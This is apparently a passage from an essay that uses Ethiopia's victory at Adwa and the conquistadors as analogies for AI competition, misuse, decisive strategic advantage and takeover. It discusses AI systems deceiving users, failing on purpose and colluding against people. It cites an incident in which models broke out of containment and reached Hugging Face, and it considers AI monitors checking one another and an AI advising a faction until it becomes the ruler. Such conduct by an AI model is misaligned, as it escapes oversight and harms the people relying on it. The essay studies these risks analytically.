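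The essay relies heavily on Menelik's cartridge factory, but his competing suppliers and his stockpile are better examples. For a state that cannot train frontier models, the equivalent would be to use several providers, keep copies of open-weight models and obtain enough chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend something similar, along with negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional computing and better basic security.

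These measures help a follower keep some independence, but they may not stop the leader from pulling further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report on competition in AI, describes how feedback could widen an early lead until followers can no longer restore the balance. A country could fall behind this way without anyone attacking it.

### Defenders against people who misuse AI

The spread of a weapon narrows the gap between strong and weak, but it also increases the total capability in circulation. Commey makes this point about open-weight models, and it was equally true of rifles. The trade that armed Menelik against Italy also supplied his conquests in the south, Samori's slave raids and the Ethiopian lords who later marched against their own government.

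Hacking shows both effects. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, for about £65 an attempt. The best models eighteen months earlier had made almost no progress. The models' attacks were still fairly easy to detect, and most real attacks exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords. Defenders can fix many of these without a frontier model. But AI systems may now be finding new flaws faster than organisations can repair them.

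In Commey's baseline, publication raises well-resourced attackers' chance of access by 39 percentage points and defenders' by 50. As a rough comparison of these two groups alone, publication does more good than harm if the attackers' access causes less than about 1.3 times as much harm as the defenders' access prevents (50 divided by 39). Counting less capable attackers lowers this threshold.

Whether wide access to AI models harms more than it protects probably depends a great deal on the kind of attack. A software company can use a model to find and repair the same flaw an attacker would exploit. But if a future model helped a small group make a dangerous pathogen, other people with the same model might not be able to develop a vaccine in time.

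Adwa is a poor guide to the misuse of AI. Menelik had to defeat one main enemy army, which marched out to meet him, while defenders against misuse face many small attackers. With the most destructive attacks, a single success could be enough to cause a disaster.

### Humanity against AI systems with aims of their own

A rifle has no goals, so Menelik could rely on an Italian Remington as much as on a French Gras. Anyone using AI to defend against a hostile AI also needs to know that their own system will not deceive them, fail on purpose or join the other side. Wider access to capable AI does not ensure that the systems are trustworthy.

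Armed allies are a closer comparison to AI than rifles are. Sebhat and Hagos turned Italian weapons against Italy before Adwa. In Mexico, the people of Tlaxcala joined Cortés against the Aztecs, their old enemy. After the victory, as Kokotajlo notes, the Spanish broke their treaties with their local allies and took control of the whole region, including Tlaxcala.

AI systems may or may not develop hostile aims. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, many reports said they had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject this description, arguing that the models pursued the task they had been given and that people had failed to contain them. That may be right, but it is not very reassuring for defenders, because a system that uses methods its owner would never have approved is hard to rely on, whatever its aims.

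#### Could AI systems check one another?

A common reply is that different organisations will build many AI systems, and that these will keep each other under control. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of this in a 2007 talk. A reader transcribed part of the talk in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Omohundro expected AI systems to think too fast for people to monitor, but suggested that other AI systems could monitor them. People and AI systems would live under a kind of constitution, and each would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke it.

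The case for this is partly statistical. If five monitors each have a 50 per cent chance of catching a dangerous action, and they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 3 per cent. If they all miss the same actions, that chance is 50 per cent. Shared training text, published research and distillation may give systems from different companies more faults in common than their separate origins suggest.

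AI systems might also cooperate against people. Kokotajlo points out that the conquistadors succeeded while fighting one another. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's side fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be good at coordinating even while they compete.

African history partly supports both views. Rivalry between the European powers helped Menelik, but those powers also settled many of their disputes by negotiation while they divided the continent. Rival AI systems might likewise check each other where their aims conflict and still make agreements that hurt people. Nobody has seen how systems powerful enough to escape human control would behave towards one another, so the hope that their rivalry would protect us rests mainly on argument.

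### Would a lag of months be short enough?

A short lag protects followers only if the leader takes longer than the lag to gain a decisive advantage. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether one AI would come to dominate, likewise compares how fast the first power-seeking AI gains power with how far behind its rivals are.

Bostrom calls the danger a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. KatjaGrace summarises his argument as starting from the observation that competing technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years apart. If AI progress is slow, such a lead matters little. If progress accelerates sharply, a project that starts just behind could be far less capable than the leader when the leader reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom also thinks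 an AI with such an advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to take control.

Gan's scenario shows how this could happen. It measures capability from 0, an AI that automates the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1 and makes about half of that progress in the last three months. By Gan's equations, a rival that follows the same path six months later and copies nothing from the leader is 0.06 behind when the leader is at 0 and 0.71 behind when the leader reaches 1. The gap in capability grows twelvefold even though the lag stays at six months. A rival that copied the leader would do better. The scenario's numbers are illustrative and don't measure how likely this outcome is.

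Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the opposing view in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. But he agreed that very fast progress could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if it took others by surprise.

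Leading AI companies are now much larger than the one in Christiano's example. One with a budget of $100 billion would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same size. It might need even less to gain control. Kokotajlo suggests that a company could take over a government through lobbying and other political means, without outproducing or defeating it.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), also by Kokotajlo, argues that even fairly gradual progress could let one project dominate. He reasons that a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to dominate during most of history, but plausibly became enough with the Industrial Revolution. If AI speeds up progress by a further ten to a hundred times, a lead of about four months to three years might be enough.

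The same scaling turns Ethiopia's lag of ten to twenty years into a lag of five weeks to two years. Today's lag of three to seven months falls inside that range, so in a period of very fast progress, a follower a few months behind would not necessarily be better placed than Menelik was.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew an important part of his earlier argument. He had assumed that a leader could easily keep the same lead in months as progress sped up. But if everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, the leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to keep that lead. If most new ideas are public, followers advance along with the leader, and the lead in months shrinks. He still thought that a company doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead.

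A lot therefore depends on how much of the progress happens inside one company and stays there. If AI systems do most of a company's research in its own data centres, fewer ideas may leave through publications or staff who change jobs.

### How fast could AI speed up AI research?

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation GovAI in September 2026, warns that AI could compress years of AI progress into months. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the paper's supporters include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic. Today a few thousand people work on frontier AI research. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, who would help build better AI systems, which would then do more research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems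 were completing 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI still automates only short pieces of the research process, that each improvement is harder to find than the last, and that faster progress will need exponentially more money and compute. In September he saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

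A later report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found an acceleration at Anthropic in late 2025 and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the blog Noahpinion, points out that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of capability and on unpublished data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes the wider problem that AI companies report different statistics and nobody has agreed which ones matter.

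People also use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses it to mean that capability becomes infinite in a finite time, and distinguishes this from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that an infinite intelligence explosion is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. He focuses on how long each round of improvement takes. If every round takes six months, no finite period can contain infinitely many. But if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds take only a year in total (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). An infinite explosion therefore requires the length of a round to shrink rapidly towards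 zero. Training runs and experiments take time, so this is hard to achieve.

A much smaller acceleration would still matter to followers. Suppose AI did 90 per cent of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Research would go ten times faster, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace, roughly the time between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-5 in 2025.

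Christiano now expects something faster than this. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to the METR report, he thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause. The survey itself predicts rapid progress in 2027 but puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year below 50 per cent. There is fairly good evidence that AI already speeds up work at the leading companies, but it is much less clear whether the speed-up will become large enough to give one of them a decisive advantage before the others catch up.

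### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The conquistadors Kokotajlo describes suggest a much more worrying lesson about AI than Adwa does. He thinks their technology would not have been enough without the strategic and diplomatic skill they had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro, for example, took an emperor hostage, as Cortés had done. An AI with similar skill could advise one human faction in a conflict, help it win, and end up as the real ruler.

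The main objection is that disease helped the conquistadors. Smallpox killed many people during the conquest of Mexico, and Pizarro arrived in Peru during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first accepted that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. He points out that neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. But Afonso captured ports, not whole empires, so his case is the least like a takeover of the world.

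Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded mainly by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states outside Europe. The importance of allies supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on diplomacy, but the deference suggests that small European forces usually could not dominate a strong state that was still intact.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only convenient examples. The three men came from the same small region at about the same time, and he says their countrymen had few failures. They did have some, including Afonso's failure to take Aden in 1513. More importantly, Cortés and Menelik are famous because they won, so neither case shows how often such victories happen. Kokotajlo's cases do support his more modest claim that such victories are possible.

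A better reason to prefer one precedent is that its conditions resemble those of AI.

| Condition | Mexico and Peru | Ethiopia | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | Two years in Mexico, while Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at their first meeting | 28 years between Magdala and Adwa | Unknown, and shorter if AI speeds up research |
| Rival sellers of the invader's weapons | None | Several | Several, at present |
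| Experience of such an opponent | None | Wars with Britain, Egypt and Italy | Long experience of rival states, very little of AI with its own aims |
| Numbers in the decisive battle | Roughly even, counting Cortés's allies | Strongly in Ethiopia's favour | Probably in favour of whoever has the most compute |

Like Ethiopia, a state that trails in AI today has rival suppliers and understands its opponents. These similarities would matter less if the leader's progress became very fast, because the trailing state would have much less time than Menelik had.

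People facing a capable AI with its own aims would be closer to the Aztecs' position, with little relevant experience and perhaps little time. They would have one advantage the Aztecs lacked, because researchers can study weaker AI systems before anyone builds dangerous ones. The faster AI improves, the less time researchers will have to learn from the weaker systems.
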